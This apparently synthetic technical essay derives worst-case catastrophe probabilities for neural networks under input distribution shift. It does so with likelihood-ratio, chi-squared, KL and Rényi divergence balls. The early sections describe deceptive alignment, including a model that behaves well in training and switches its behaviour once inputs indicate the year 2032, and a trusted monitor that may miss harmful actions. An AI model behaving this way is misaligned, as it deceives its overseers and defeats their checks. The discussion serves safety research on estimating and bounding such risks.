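# Divergence-ball worst cases for rare neural network catastrophes

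## Rare catastrophes and the input distribution they are measured on

Low probability estimation estimates how often a machine learning model shows a specified behaviour that is too rare to appear in any feasible number of random trials. The work mostly concerns catastrophic behaviour, which developers never want to see. Each estimate applies to a particular input distribution, but the inputs a model receives after release may follow a different one. A divergence-ball worst case allows for this difference by finding the highest catastrophe probability among all input distributions within a fixed statistical distance of the original.

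A standard illustration is the imaginary engineering assistant in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A powerful AI system M reads a project description x and suggests an action, M(x). A catastrophe detector C outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm, such as by creating a doomsday device, and 0 otherwise. ARC reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not qualify. Project descriptions are drawn at random from a base distribution, P. The catastrophe event, A, is the set of descriptions for which C(M(x)) = 1, and the quantity to estimate is the base probability, p = P(A).

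In this scenario, ARC assumes that the detector C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, that it is feasible to find a useful assistant that never triggers C, and that running C is practical during training but not on every output afterwards. ARC acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build such a detector. In its default sketch, a weaker, trusted model gets plenty of extra time to check the stronger model's proposals, but it may have no chance of recognising some harmful actions. Any catastrophe that C misses lies outside A, so neither p nor any worst case computed from p covers it.

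The simplest way to estimate p is to draw descriptions from P, run M and C on each, and count the catastrophes. If p is one in a billion, a million trials have about a one in a thousand chance of producing any catastrophes, and a billion trials still produce none 37% of the time. A million trials without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only probabilities above about three in a million. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the sample mean is almost always 0 when p is well below one over the number of samples, so it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

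*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, a catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance per query happens once a day on average. The same probability would hardly matter for a system that ran a few thousand times.

### Estimating without finding a bad input

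Developers can improve on blind sampling with adversarial training. A red team searches for inputs that make M behave catastrophically, and the developers train M until those inputs no longer do so. ARC describes several ways this can fall short. Users may by chance enter inputs the red team never considered, or they may search for bad inputs on purpose with more resources than the red team had. A capable system might also deliberately behave well whenever it suspects it is in training, which ARC calls deceptive alignment.

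*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example of this last case, a model that behaves exactly as its developers want until its inputs show that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. To catch this by search, a tester has to forge documents from 2032 without inconsistencies that the model could detect, which may be very hard. But the mechanism that switches the behavior is somewhere in the network, so someone who could read the network might find it.

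ARC wants estimates of p that do not depend on producing an input in A. In its sketch of such an estimate, C flags an action only when the action's internal representation is too large in 20 particular directions at once. Suppose an analyst finds, for each direction, a feature inside M that pushes the action that way and is active on 1% of inputs. Treating the features as independent gives an estimate of (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. Wu and Hilton give a cleaner example, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

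The estimates would not have to be precise to be useful. ARC argues that catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign assistant is unlikely to take one by accident. A deceptive assistant will occasionally mistake a test for the real thing and act. Its p may be tiny but still far higher than the benign model's, so a rough estimate could distinguish the two. This remains a hope, because most of the methods it requires do not exist yet. In ARC's own experiments on small transformers, methods that search for bad inputs have so far done better than the alternatives. ARC is still pursuing the agenda, which its executive director describes in *returning to arc* as an ambitious bet.

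### One number, one distribution

These methods, if they work, estimate the probability of catastrophe under the input distribution P. Hilton's main reason for caring about tiny probabilities is that they can rise a lot under distribution shift, when the inputs in use stop following the distribution that the developer tested on. But the estimate only covers inputs from before the shift. A member of Hilton's audience asked him why the catastrophe probability on an ordinary distribution should be representative of an adversarial one. He answered that adversarial training has the same difficulty, since it also requires someone to come up with plausible situations, but added that he was not sure this was a very good answer. ARC also acknowledges in an appendix that, because of distributional shift, estimates on a fixed input distribution might be "highly uninformative" about the probability of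 catastrophe in practice.

The shift can happen without an attacker. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) lists both jailbreaks, which are prompts built to defeat a model's safety training, and goal misgeneralization, in which a model carries an unintended goal into new situations without an attack. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They measured that probability over repeated answers to a fixed query, so it is not the same as p, but their result suggests that a change in how people phrase requests could matter.

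The difficulty also affects the estimate of p itself. In his critique *Low Probability Estimation*, the former ARC researcher Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, where each property appears in only 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But if they tend to occur together, so that one prompt in 100,000 has all three, the true probability is more than a million times higher, and a sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. Matolcsi points out that this correlation is a property of the real-world inputs, not of the model. On his account, ARC's position is that an estimate need only reflect what the model in some sense "knows". He calls this reasonable but doubts that such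 estimates can usefully predict ordinary misbehaviour, because he expects that in most cases the model won't "know" how often something will trigger it.

The main remedy from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to widen the input distribution P. Developers could add noise to the training inputs, or treat the red team's whole procedure as a distribution and estimate its small chance of success. Wu and Hilton similarly propose a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to any input the model could receive in deployment. Hilton would randomise details that a forger cannot get right, such as the name of the president in 2032. But the catastrophic inputs found by adding noise may look nothing like those that occur in use, and ARC grants that some dangerous inputs may be foreseeable only to the AI system. How to handle realistic input distributions is still largely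 an open question. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the current programme, lists this as a necessary ingredient on which ARC has spent very little time.

How much this matters depends on what the estimate is for, and Matolcsi distinguishes two uses. A developer might only want to push the estimate down in training, in which case P can be any distribution on which the estimate is high. Or the developer might want a real probability for a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy). The second use requires an explanation of how p relates to what will happen once the inputs change.

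### Likelihood ratios and three kinds of ball

A different response leaves P alone and limits how far the distribution of real inputs may depart from it. The divergence ball contains every shifted distribution Q whose divergence from P, under a chosen measure, is at most a chosen radius. The reported figure is the worst-case probability q, the highest value of Q(A) over the ball. This avoids having to guess which Q will occur, but for rare events q depends heavily on the chosen radius and divergence measure.

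Suppose a toy version of the engineering assistant receives only four different project descriptions, and only its plan for the chemical reactor triggers C. The reactor description has probability 0.01, so p = 0.01. Under the shifted distribution Q, users ask about reactors five times as often.

| Project | P | Q | L = Q/P | P × (L − 1)² | Q × ln L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.020 | −0.089 |
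| Water pump | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Circuit board | 0.24 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Chemical reactor (catastrophic) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.195 | 0.058 |

The fourth column gives the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable an input is under Q than under P. For continuous inputs, L is the ratio of densities, dQ/dP. The average of L under P is always 1, so if Q makes reactors more common, it must make some other inputs less common.

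The ratio L makes sense only where P is positive or both probabilities are zero. If a fifth description, a satellite, had probability zero under P but one in a million under Q, L would have no finite value there. Absolute continuity rules this out by requiring Q to give zero probability to everything to which P gives zero. Every Q in the balls below satisfies this condition.

The likelihood-ratio ball is the simplest and contains every Q for which L is at most some number G everywhere. The Q in the table has a largest ratio of 5, so it belongs to the ball when G is 5 or more. If each input has a loss, the highest average loss under any Q in the ball equals the average loss over the worst 1/G of cases under P, which is the worst fifth when G = 5. In finance, this average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 1/G.

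The chi-squared ball contains every Q for which the average of (L − 1)² under P is at most c, so it limits all the ratios together instead of only the largest. In the toy case the average is 0.020 + 0.015 + 0.160 = 0.195. The reactor has only 1% of the base probability but accounts for more than four fifths of this total, because squaring gives large ratios more weight. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) defines the divergence this way, while *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss, 2026) halves it, which would give 0.0975 for the same P and Q.

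The KL ball contains every Q whose Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q||P) is at most r. This divergence is the average of ln L under Q, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. Here the terms come to −0.089 + 0.067 + 0.080 = 0.058 nats. The logarithm gives the reactor much less weight than the square did, and the reactor's term is now smaller in absolute value than the bridge's, where the ratio is only 0.8. Exchanging P and Q changes the value to 0.042 nats for this pair, which is called the reverse KL divergence.

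All three limits bound a φ-divergence, which is the average of φ(L) under P for some convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(L) = (L − 1)² gives chi-squared, and φ(L) = L ln L gives KL. For the likelihood-ratio ball, φ is zero up to G and infinite beyond it, which is less smooth but still valid. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) includes this case, which corresponds to CVaR, among the φ-divergences.

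The approach comes from distributionally robust optimization, a branch of operations research in which a decision-maker picks the option that does best under the worst distribution in some set. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Later researchers applied the idea to option pricing, and in 1999 Artzner and colleagues showed that a broad class of financial risk measures amounts to worst-case expectations over sets of distributions. Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced divergence balls around a reference distribution in 2013. In that literature the reference is typically a record of past data and the radius reflects the uncertainty that remains given those data, so it can shrink towards zero as data accumulate. The engineering assistant's radius instead reflects how far future users' requests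 may differ from P, which collecting more samples from P does not change.

Aigner-Horev and colleagues review a result showing that q, the worst-case probability of a catastrophe inside the ball, depends on the catastrophe event only through its base probability p. For a given radius, a model that fails on reactors and a model that fails on some obscure style of poem therefore have the same worst case if they have the same p, whatever goes on inside the network. But if P(A) = 0, then Q(A) = 0 for every Q in the ball, however large the radius. In the toy case, raising G, c or r lets more weight move among bridges, pumps, circuit boards and reactors, but never puts any on satellites.

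## Formulas for the worst case under likelihood-ratio, chi-squared and KL limits

The short proof that q depends on A only through p reduces the search over every distribution in the ball to a search for one number.

### From many likelihood ratios to two

For any Q in a divergence ball, we can replace the likelihood ratio L of each input in A with the average of L over A, and that of every other input with the average outside A, weighting both averages by the inputs' base probabilities. In the toy case of the engineering assistant, A contains only the reactor, which keeps its ratio of 5. Bridges, water pumps and circuit boards had ratios of 0.80, 1.00 and 1.25, and now all have 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

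The new ratios still average 1 under P, so they define a probability distribution. Q(A) stays the same because it equals p times the average of L over A. The divergence cannot rise because it is the P-average of a convex function φ(L), and by Jensen's inequality a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. In the toy case, the chi-squared divergence falls from 0.195 to 0.162 and the KL divergence from 0.058 to 0.041 nats. Part of the original Q's divergence came from changing the relative frequencies of requests for bridges and circuit boards, which did not make reactors more common.

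It is therefore enough to consider distributions with one ratio on A and another outside it. If the shift raises the probability of A to q, the ratio must be q/p on A and (1 − q)/(1 − p) elsewhere. The worst case is the largest q between p and 1 that satisfies

p φ(q/p) + (1 − p) φ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ radius.

This reduction comes from research on chance constraints, which require a design to meet some condition with at least a given probability. Hu and Hong proved it for KL balls in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2013). Jiang and Guan covered a wider class of divergences in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program* (2016). Aigner-Horev and colleagues gave the averaging proof above in August 2026, when they restated the result for classifier errors.

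Since q never falls as p rises, two models tested on the same P rank the same way by q as by p, until both reach q = 1 and tie. Hu and Hong draw this conclusion for KL balls, where the decision that minimises the ordinary probability of failure also minimises the worst-case probability. So the calculation cannot help a developer choose between two models, and only helps them judge whether p is low enough.

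### The likelihood-ratio ball

Q(A) is the P-average of L, counting only inputs in A. If L never exceeds G, then Q(A) is at most Gp. To reach this value, set L = G on A and lower the ratio elsewhere to (1 − Gp)/(1 − p), which keeps the average at 1. This works until Gp reaches 1. For any larger p, a ratio of 1/p on A and zero elsewhere is within the limit and puts all the probability on A. So

q = min(1, Gp).

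The CVaR reading gives the same answer. If a catastrophe has a loss of 1 and every other outcome has a loss of 0, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 1/G of cases under P. When p is below 1/G, these cases include all of A and some harmless inputs, so their average loss is p divided by 1/G, which is Gp. With G = 5 and p = 0.01, the worst fifth of requests includes every reactor request, and one in twenty requests in that fifth is a reactor request.

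No event's probability can grow by more than a factor of G, so a tiny probability stays tiny. But this bound has to hold for every input, including inputs so rare under P that nobody has data on them. To defend G = 5, a developer must argue that no kind of request becomes more than five times as common after release, even a kind that makes up one request in a billion.

### The chi-squared ball

With φ(L) = (L − 1)², the two terms of the condition are (q − p)²/p and (q − p)²/(1 − p). They add up to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), which must be at most c. Solving for q gives

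q = p + √(c p(1 − p)).

This reaches 1 when 1 − p = cp, so q = 1 whenever p ≥ 1/(1 + c). Aigner-Horev and colleagues derive the same formula in their own normalisation.

The square root comes from the standard deviation of a variable that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, which is √(p(1 − p)) under P. Within a chi-squared ball, its mean can rise by at most √c standard deviations. For very small p, the worst case q is close to √(cp). It goes to zero as p does, but the ratio q/p is about √(c/p), which grows without limit as p shrinks.

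The same square root appears in research on how sensitive a rare event's probability p is to small changes in a model's parameters. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, start from a standard bound based on the Cramér–Rao inequality. It limits the relative change in p per unit change in the parameter to √((1 − p)/p) times a constant that depends on the model. They call this bound "rather useless" for rare events because they expect the true sensitivity to be of order 1. Their replacement uses the whole distribution of the score, the rate at which the log-density changes with the parameter.

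For a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a moving mean, the replacement bound is √(2 ln(1/p)). At p = 10⁻¹⁰ this is about 7, while the Cramér–Rao bound is 100,000. The larger figure is correct for the ball, because some distribution that close to P raises the probability of A that fast. But that distribution has to put its extra probability specifically on A, which moving a bell curve does not do.

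### The KL ball

With φ(L) = L ln L, the condition becomes

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ r.

The left side increases as q rises from p, so the worst case is the q at which the left side equals r. This q has no formula in elementary functions, but a computer can find it by bisection. At q = 1 the left side is ln(1/p), so the worst case is 1 whenever p ≥ exp(−r).

There is also a dual form, which replaces the search for the worst Q with a minimisation over one positive number α:

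q = minimum over α of α ln(1 + p(exp(1/α) − 1)) + αr.

When p is at least exp(−r), the minimum becomes a limit as α goes to zero. Hu and Hong derive the dual with Lagrange multipliers, but Jensen's inequality gives the upper bound more quickly. Let H be 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. The Q-average of H/α − ln L is the Q-average of ln(exp(H/α)/L), which is at most the logarithm of the Q-average of exp(H/α)/L. Dividing by L turns a Q-average into a P-average, so the bound is ln(1 + p(exp(1/α) − 1)). The Q-average of ln L is the KL divergence, which is at most r. Rearranging shows that Q(A) is at most the expression above for every α, so a developer who picks a poor α still gets a valid upper bound.

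Equality holds only if exp(H/α)/L is constant, so L must be proportional to exp(H/α), which statisticians call exponential tilting. The worst-case distribution multiplies the odds of A by exp(1/α) and leaves the relative probabilities within A, and within its complement, unchanged. In the toy case, reactors become much more likely, while the probabilities of bridges, pumps and circuit boards all fall by the same factor. When p is at least exp(−r), the worst-case distribution is P restricted to A.

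To see what happens for tiny p, write the KL condition as q ln(1/p), minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, plus a term that is negligible when p is small. The entropy lies between 0 and ln 2. For any p below exp(−r), this gives

r/ln(1/p) ≤ q ≤ (r + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

So q goes to zero with p, but only as fast as one over the number of digits in 1/p. The lower bound, r/ln(1/p), is also the leading-order approximation to q for small p, but q approaches it slowly. At r = 1 and p = 10⁻¹⁰, the bound is 0.043 and the exact worst case is 0.052.

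This is because a small KL divergence is enough to make rare inputs common. Raising the probability of A from p to q adds about q ln(q/p) to the KL divergence and about q²/p to the chi-squared divergence. If q is 1% and p is one in a billion, the KL term is 0.16 nats and the chi-squared term is 100,000.

Hu and Hong also calculate how small p must be to keep the worst case within a target. For a target of 5%, p must be at most 0.025 at radius 0.01, 0.0027 at radius 0.1, and about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ at radius 1. They acknowledge that a radius well above the target can lead to "extreme conservativeness". For a target of 0.1% at radius 1, the same equation gives a limit on p of about 10⁻⁴³⁸. No estimate of a neural network's catastrophe probability is likely to support a value that small.

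| Ball | Worst case q | q = 1 from | q for very small p | p needed for a small target t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, limit G | Gp | p = 1/G | Gp | t/G |
| Chi-squared, radius c | p + √(c p(1 − p)) | p = 1/(1 + c) | √(cp) | about t²/c |
| KL, radius r | solution of the KL equation | p = exp(−r) | r/ln(1/p) | about (t/e) exp(−r/t) |

Most shifts inside a KL ball raise the probability of catastrophe far less than the worst one does. Hu and Hong show this indirectly by replacing the event with a normally distributed loss. The distribution with the highest average loss is then the same normal distribution, shifted up by √(2r) standard deviations, or one standard deviation at r = 0.5. If a catastrophe means exceeding a threshold that P exceeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰, this shift raises its probability to about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The distribution tilted toward the catastrophe has the same KL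 divergence but raises the probability to 2.7%.

### Rényi divergence between the three cases

The three balls belong to one family. The Rényi divergence of order a, for a above 1, is

D_a = ln(P-average of L^a)/(a − 1).

Hölder's inequality, applied to the product of L and the indicator of A, gives

Q(A) ≤ (P-average of L^a)^(1/a) × p^((a − 1)/a) = (p exp(D_a))^((a − 1)/a).

In *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019), Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues prove a more general bound that reduces to this one for events. They define Rényi divergence as D_a divided by a, so their formula looks slightly different.

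As a goes to infinity, D_a becomes the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio and the exponent goes to 1, so the bound becomes Gp. At a = 2, D_a is ln(1 + c), where c is the chi-squared divergence, and the bound is √((1 + c)p). This is slightly above the exact chi-squared formula, but it also shrinks like √p and reaches 1 at the same p. As a falls to 1, D_a becomes the KL divergence and the exponent falls to zero, which makes the bound uninformative. This is consistent with the KL worst case, which shrinks more slowly than any power of p.

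Aigner-Horev and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for every order a above 1, and both have the exponent (a − 1)/a for small p. A better proof could therefore improve the constant but not the exponent.

D_a never falls as a rises, so the balls also nest. Every Q with a largest likelihood ratio of G has a chi-squared divergence of at most G − 1 and a KL divergence of at most ln G. With these radii, all three worst cases reach 1 at p = 1/G, but they quickly separate as p falls below that. At p = 0.01 and G = 5, the worst case is 0.05 under the likelihood-ratio limit, 0.21 under chi-squared and 0.50 under KL.

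The likelihood-ratio ball gives a developer the mildest worst case, but Birrell and colleagues object that a limit on the ratio is often unrealistic, because it forces the tail of Q to thin out at least as fast as the tail of P. Their example is an exponential distribution whose rate slows down. Suppose the lengths of project descriptions follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000 words, and the mean doubles after release. The ratio for a description of t words is then ½ exp(t/2000), which has no upper limit, so no likelihood-ratio ball contains this fairly ordinary shift. No chi-squared ball contains it either, because the average of L² is infinite. A KL ball can contain it, because its KL divergence is only 0.31 nats.

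Suppose the assistant behaves catastrophically only on descriptions longer than 20,000 words. The base probability is exp(−20), about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the shift raises it to exp(−10), about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The KL ball of radius 0.31 gives a worst-case probability of 2%. The Rényi divergence of this shift is finite for orders below 2, and the tightest bound, at an order near 1.92, is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, four times the true value.

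This matches what Birrell and colleagues found more generally. Each Rényi-based bound they plotted was tighter than the KL bound for sufficiently rare events and looser for common ones. They explain that KL divergence limits only the average of ln L under Q, while the probability of a rare event depends on how often ln L is very large. They recommend computing both bounds and taking the smaller. The Rényi-based bounds require more information about the shift, though. In the example I assumed its exact form, but a developer who does not know it would have to justify limits on high moments of L.

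### Agreement with results on heavy tails

Insurers have a similar problem with very large claims. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) studies a loss X whose probability of exceeding x falls roughly as x^(−β), where β is the tail index. A smaller β means that extreme losses are more common. For each threshold x, the paper finds the highest probability that X exceeds x under any distribution in a ball.

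Their general rule for very rare events follows from the two-value condition. When p is tiny, the ratio outside A stays close to 1 in most of the cases they consider, so the term p φ(q/p) accounts for almost the whole radius. The growth factor q/p is therefore about the value of L at which φ(L) equals the radius divided by p, so it depends on how fast φ grows for large ratios.

For chi-squared balls, the worst-case tail index is β/2, which is what √(cp) gives when p falls as x^(−β). For Rényi balls of order a, it is β(a − 1)/a, which agrees with Hölder's inequality. For KL balls, the worst-case probability falls as r/(β ln x), which matches r/ln(1/p). Birghila and colleagues also cover divergences for which φ(L) grows only in proportion to L, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For these, the worst-case probability approaches a positive constant as p goes to zero.

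The KL result also explains a warning in Hu and Hong's paper. If the loss has a heavy tail, its worst-case average over a KL ball is infinite, however small the radius. A catastrophe probability avoids this problem because its loss is either 0 or 1. But a developer who weighted catastrophes by harm, with no upper limit, could get an infinite worst case.

Birghila and colleagues tested their bounds on 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990. They fitted a curve with a tail index of 2.03 to the largest 5% of claims. They then computed worst cases for a Hellinger ball, which limits the P-average of a power of L. They chose a power of 2.86 to match the uncertainty in the fitted tail index, and estimated a radius of 0.01. The worst case was only slightly more pessimistic than the ordinary 95% confidence interval. This is reassuring about the fitted curve, but the radius covered only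 the curve's misfit to past claims and did not account for later changes in the claims.

### When the same input can go either way

So far, we have assumed that each input either always or never leads to a catastrophe. But a language model that samples its words at random may cause a catastrophe on some attempts at an input and not on others. Let g(x) be the probability that input x leads to a catastrophe. The base probability p is the average of g under P. If the input distribution shifts from P to Q, the probability of catastrophe becomes the average of g under Q. Angell and colleagues measured g for particular inputs.

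If g is the same for every input, changing the inputs has no effect, and the worst case is p for any ball. In all other cases, the formulas above give an upper limit. We can treat the model's random choice as part of the input by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and counting a catastrophe when u is below g(x). This event has probability p, so the formulas apply to it. But the ball around this enlarged distribution also contains shifts that make low values of u more common, which users cannot do by changing what they ask. Shifts in x alone keep the same divergences and form a subset of this ball, so their worst case cannot be higher.

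The exact value for each ball depends on how g varies:

- In a likelihood-ratio ball, it is the average of g over the worst 1/G of inputs.
- In a chi-squared ball, it is at most p + √(c V), where V is the variance of g under P. V is at most p(1 − p), and equals it only when g is always 0 or 1.
- In a KL ball, Hu and Hong's dual still works, with the P-average of exp(g/α) in place of 1 + p(exp(1/α) − 1).

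Suppose that 1% of inputs each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest have none, so p = 10⁻⁵. With c = 1, the ordinary chi-squared formula gives 0.0032. Taking account of g lowers this to 0.00011. The ordinary figure is impossible here, because no input has a catastrophe probability above 0.001.

To use the lower figure, a developer needs information about the variance of g. In principle, two independent answers to each input are enough, because the probability that both are catastrophic is the average of g². For the events that matter here, that probability is even smaller than p and so harder to measure. Without this information, the developer has to use the formula that depends only on p.

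### Certificates for image classifiers

Researchers have already used divergence balls to certify neural networks. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and the most common label wins. An attacker who alters the image slightly moves the centre of the noise distribution. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham et al., 2020) uses a divergence ball that contains every distribution the attacker could produce, and bounds how far the votes can change within that ball.

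Here the radius is known. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the attacker moves the image by a distance d, the KL divergence is exactly d²/(2σ²). The probabilities are also much larger than those of catastrophes. Suppose a wrong label gets 10% of the votes and d = σ. Under the KL formula, its share can rise to 50%, while the exact limit for Gaussian noise, which Cohen et al. derived in 2019, is 39%. For an event with probability 10⁻¹⁰ and the same move, the KL formula gives 2.7% and the exact limit is 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the KL relaxation, which loses little accuracy for a vote share, is almost useless for a rare catastrophe.

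*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber et al., 2022) later applied the approach to changes in the whole data distribution. It bounds a model's average loss over all distributions within a chosen Hellinger distance of the original, using only the mean and variance of the loss. This is closer to the engineering assistant's problem, but the radius is no longer known. Gaussian noise fixes how far an attacker can move the distribution around one image, but there is no similar calculation for how far users' requests will move after release.

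## How large the worst case is for actual numbers

It is fairer to compare a likelihood-ratio ball with the smallest chi-squared and KL balls that contain it than to set G, c and r to the same number. A KL radius of 5 nats, for example, permits far more drastic shifts than a ratio limit of 5.

### Matching the radii

These radii follow from the nesting of the Rényi family. If L never exceeds G, the chi-squared divergence is at most G − 1, which in turn implies that the KL divergence is at most ln G. The radii can't be smaller, because conditioning P on an event of probability 1/G reaches all three limits at once.

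With G = e, the radii are 2.718 for the likelihood ratio, 1.718 for chi-squared and 1 nat for KL. Expressed as Rényi divergences of infinite order, order 2 and order 1 respectively, all three radii equal 1 nat. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) describes these divergences in detail.

In the toy case of the engineering assistant, requests about reactors became five times as common. That shift falls outside the likelihood-ratio ball with G = e. It is well inside the other two balls, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.195 and a KL divergence of 0.058 nats.

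### Worst cases from 10⁻³ to 10⁻³⁰

The table gives the worst-case probability q at the matched radii, and at two smaller KL radii.

| Base probability p | Likelihood ratio, G = e | Chi-squared, c = 1.718 | KL, r = 1 | KL, r = 0.1 | KL, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.042 | 0.22 | 0.037 | 0.0082 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0013 | 0.095 | 0.012 | 0.0016 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.059 | 0.0068 | 0.00079 |
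| 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.043 | 0.0047 | 0.00052 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.024 | 0.0026 | 0.00027 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.016 | 0.0016 | 0.00017 |

For the likelihood-ratio ball, q is 2.7 times p in every row, so a tiny probability can grow only modestly, in both relative and absolute terms, when the inputs shift.

Whether the chi-squared worst case is only "modestly" larger than the base probability depends on whether the increase is measured in relative or absolute terms. The worst case is 41,000 times the base probability at p = 10⁻⁹ and more than 10¹⁵ times at p = 10⁻³⁰. Both worst cases are still small in absolute terms, but whether they are small enough depends on how heavily the system is used. At a billion requests a day, a base probability of 10⁻²⁰ means one catastrophe every 270 million years, while the chi-squared worst case means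 about one a week.

The claim is false for the KL ball at radius 1, where a one-in-a-billion catastrophe can reach a probability of 5.9%. Lowering p by 27 orders of magnitude, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻³⁰, reduces q only by a factor of 14. Shrinking the radius is more effective. At p = 10⁻⁹, going from 1 nat to 0.1 reduces q from 0.059 to 0.0068. Getting q that low at a radius of 1 nat would require lowering p to about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷. But even a radius of 0.01 nats lets a one-in-a-billion event become nearly 800,000 times as likely, and the toy shift was almost six times that radius.

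Blanchet, Lam and colleagues (2017) point out in *Applied Robust Performance Analysis for Actuarial Applications* that the worst-case distribution is a mixture of P and P restricted to the rare event A, which makes the KL figures easier to understand. The restricted distribution has a KL divergence from P of ln(1/p), which is 20.7 nats at p = 10⁻⁹ and only 69 nats at p = 10⁻³⁰. KL divergence is convex, so a mixture that gives the restricted distribution 5% weight has at most 5% of its divergence, or about 1 nat at p = 10⁻⁹.

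The worst-case distribution for r = 1 and p = 10⁻⁹ has a chi-squared divergence of 3.5 million, about two million times the limit of the matched chi-squared ball.

### How small p must be, and how large the shift

A developer may prefer to start from a worst case they could accept. Suppose q must stay below one in a thousand. Then p can be as high as 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ under the likelihood-ratio limit, but must be below 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ under chi-squared, which is demanding but conceivable. For the KL ball, the limit on p is about 10⁻⁴³⁸ at radius 1, as found earlier, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ at radius 0.1, and 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ at radius 0.01. So a KL guarantee at this level is feasible only if the developer can defend a radius of around 0.01 nats.

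Blanchet and colleagues work through a similar problem for an insurer that wants enough capital to cover its losses with probability 99.5%. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the insurer trusts this model completely, it needs capital of 5.3. Allowing for a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, Blanchet and colleagues get about 20, using the lower bound r/ln(1/p) as an approximation. Solving the KL equation exactly gives about 26, and with capital of only 20 the worst-case probability of a shortfall would be 0.7% instead of 0.5%. The matched chi-squared ball requires 8.4, and the matched likelihood-ratio ball 5.4. The capital requirement therefore depends far more on the choice of divergence than on whether the model's misfit is zero or 0.1 nats.

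The same equations can also give the smallest shift that raises p to a chosen level. Starting from p = 10⁻⁹:

| Probability after the shift | Largest ratio needed | Chi-squared needed | KL needed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000006 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 |
| 1/2 | 5 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 9.7 |
| 1 | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 20.7 |

*Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) uses this idea to define a general measure of robustness, called stability. A system's stability is the smallest KL divergence D(Q||P) at which its average loss reaches a chosen threshold. If a catastrophe has a loss of 1 and everything else has a loss of 0, the stability is the figure in the last column.

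Their main argument for the measure is that engineers can more easily say how much loss they would tolerate than how many nats of shift to expect. They compare it to the debate over smoking and lung cancer, in which researchers worked out how strong an unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, would have to be to explain away the link. It would have had to be unrealistically strong, which made the finding credible.

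A developer who argues this way still has to judge which shifts are unrealistic, and that judgment depends on which divergence they use. The toy shift has more than four times the KL divergence needed to raise a catastrophe's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand. But its chi-squared divergence is about 5,000 times too small to do this, and its largest ratio is 200,000 times too small. The developer would therefore conclude that the system is fragile if they used KL, but very robust if they used either of the other two.

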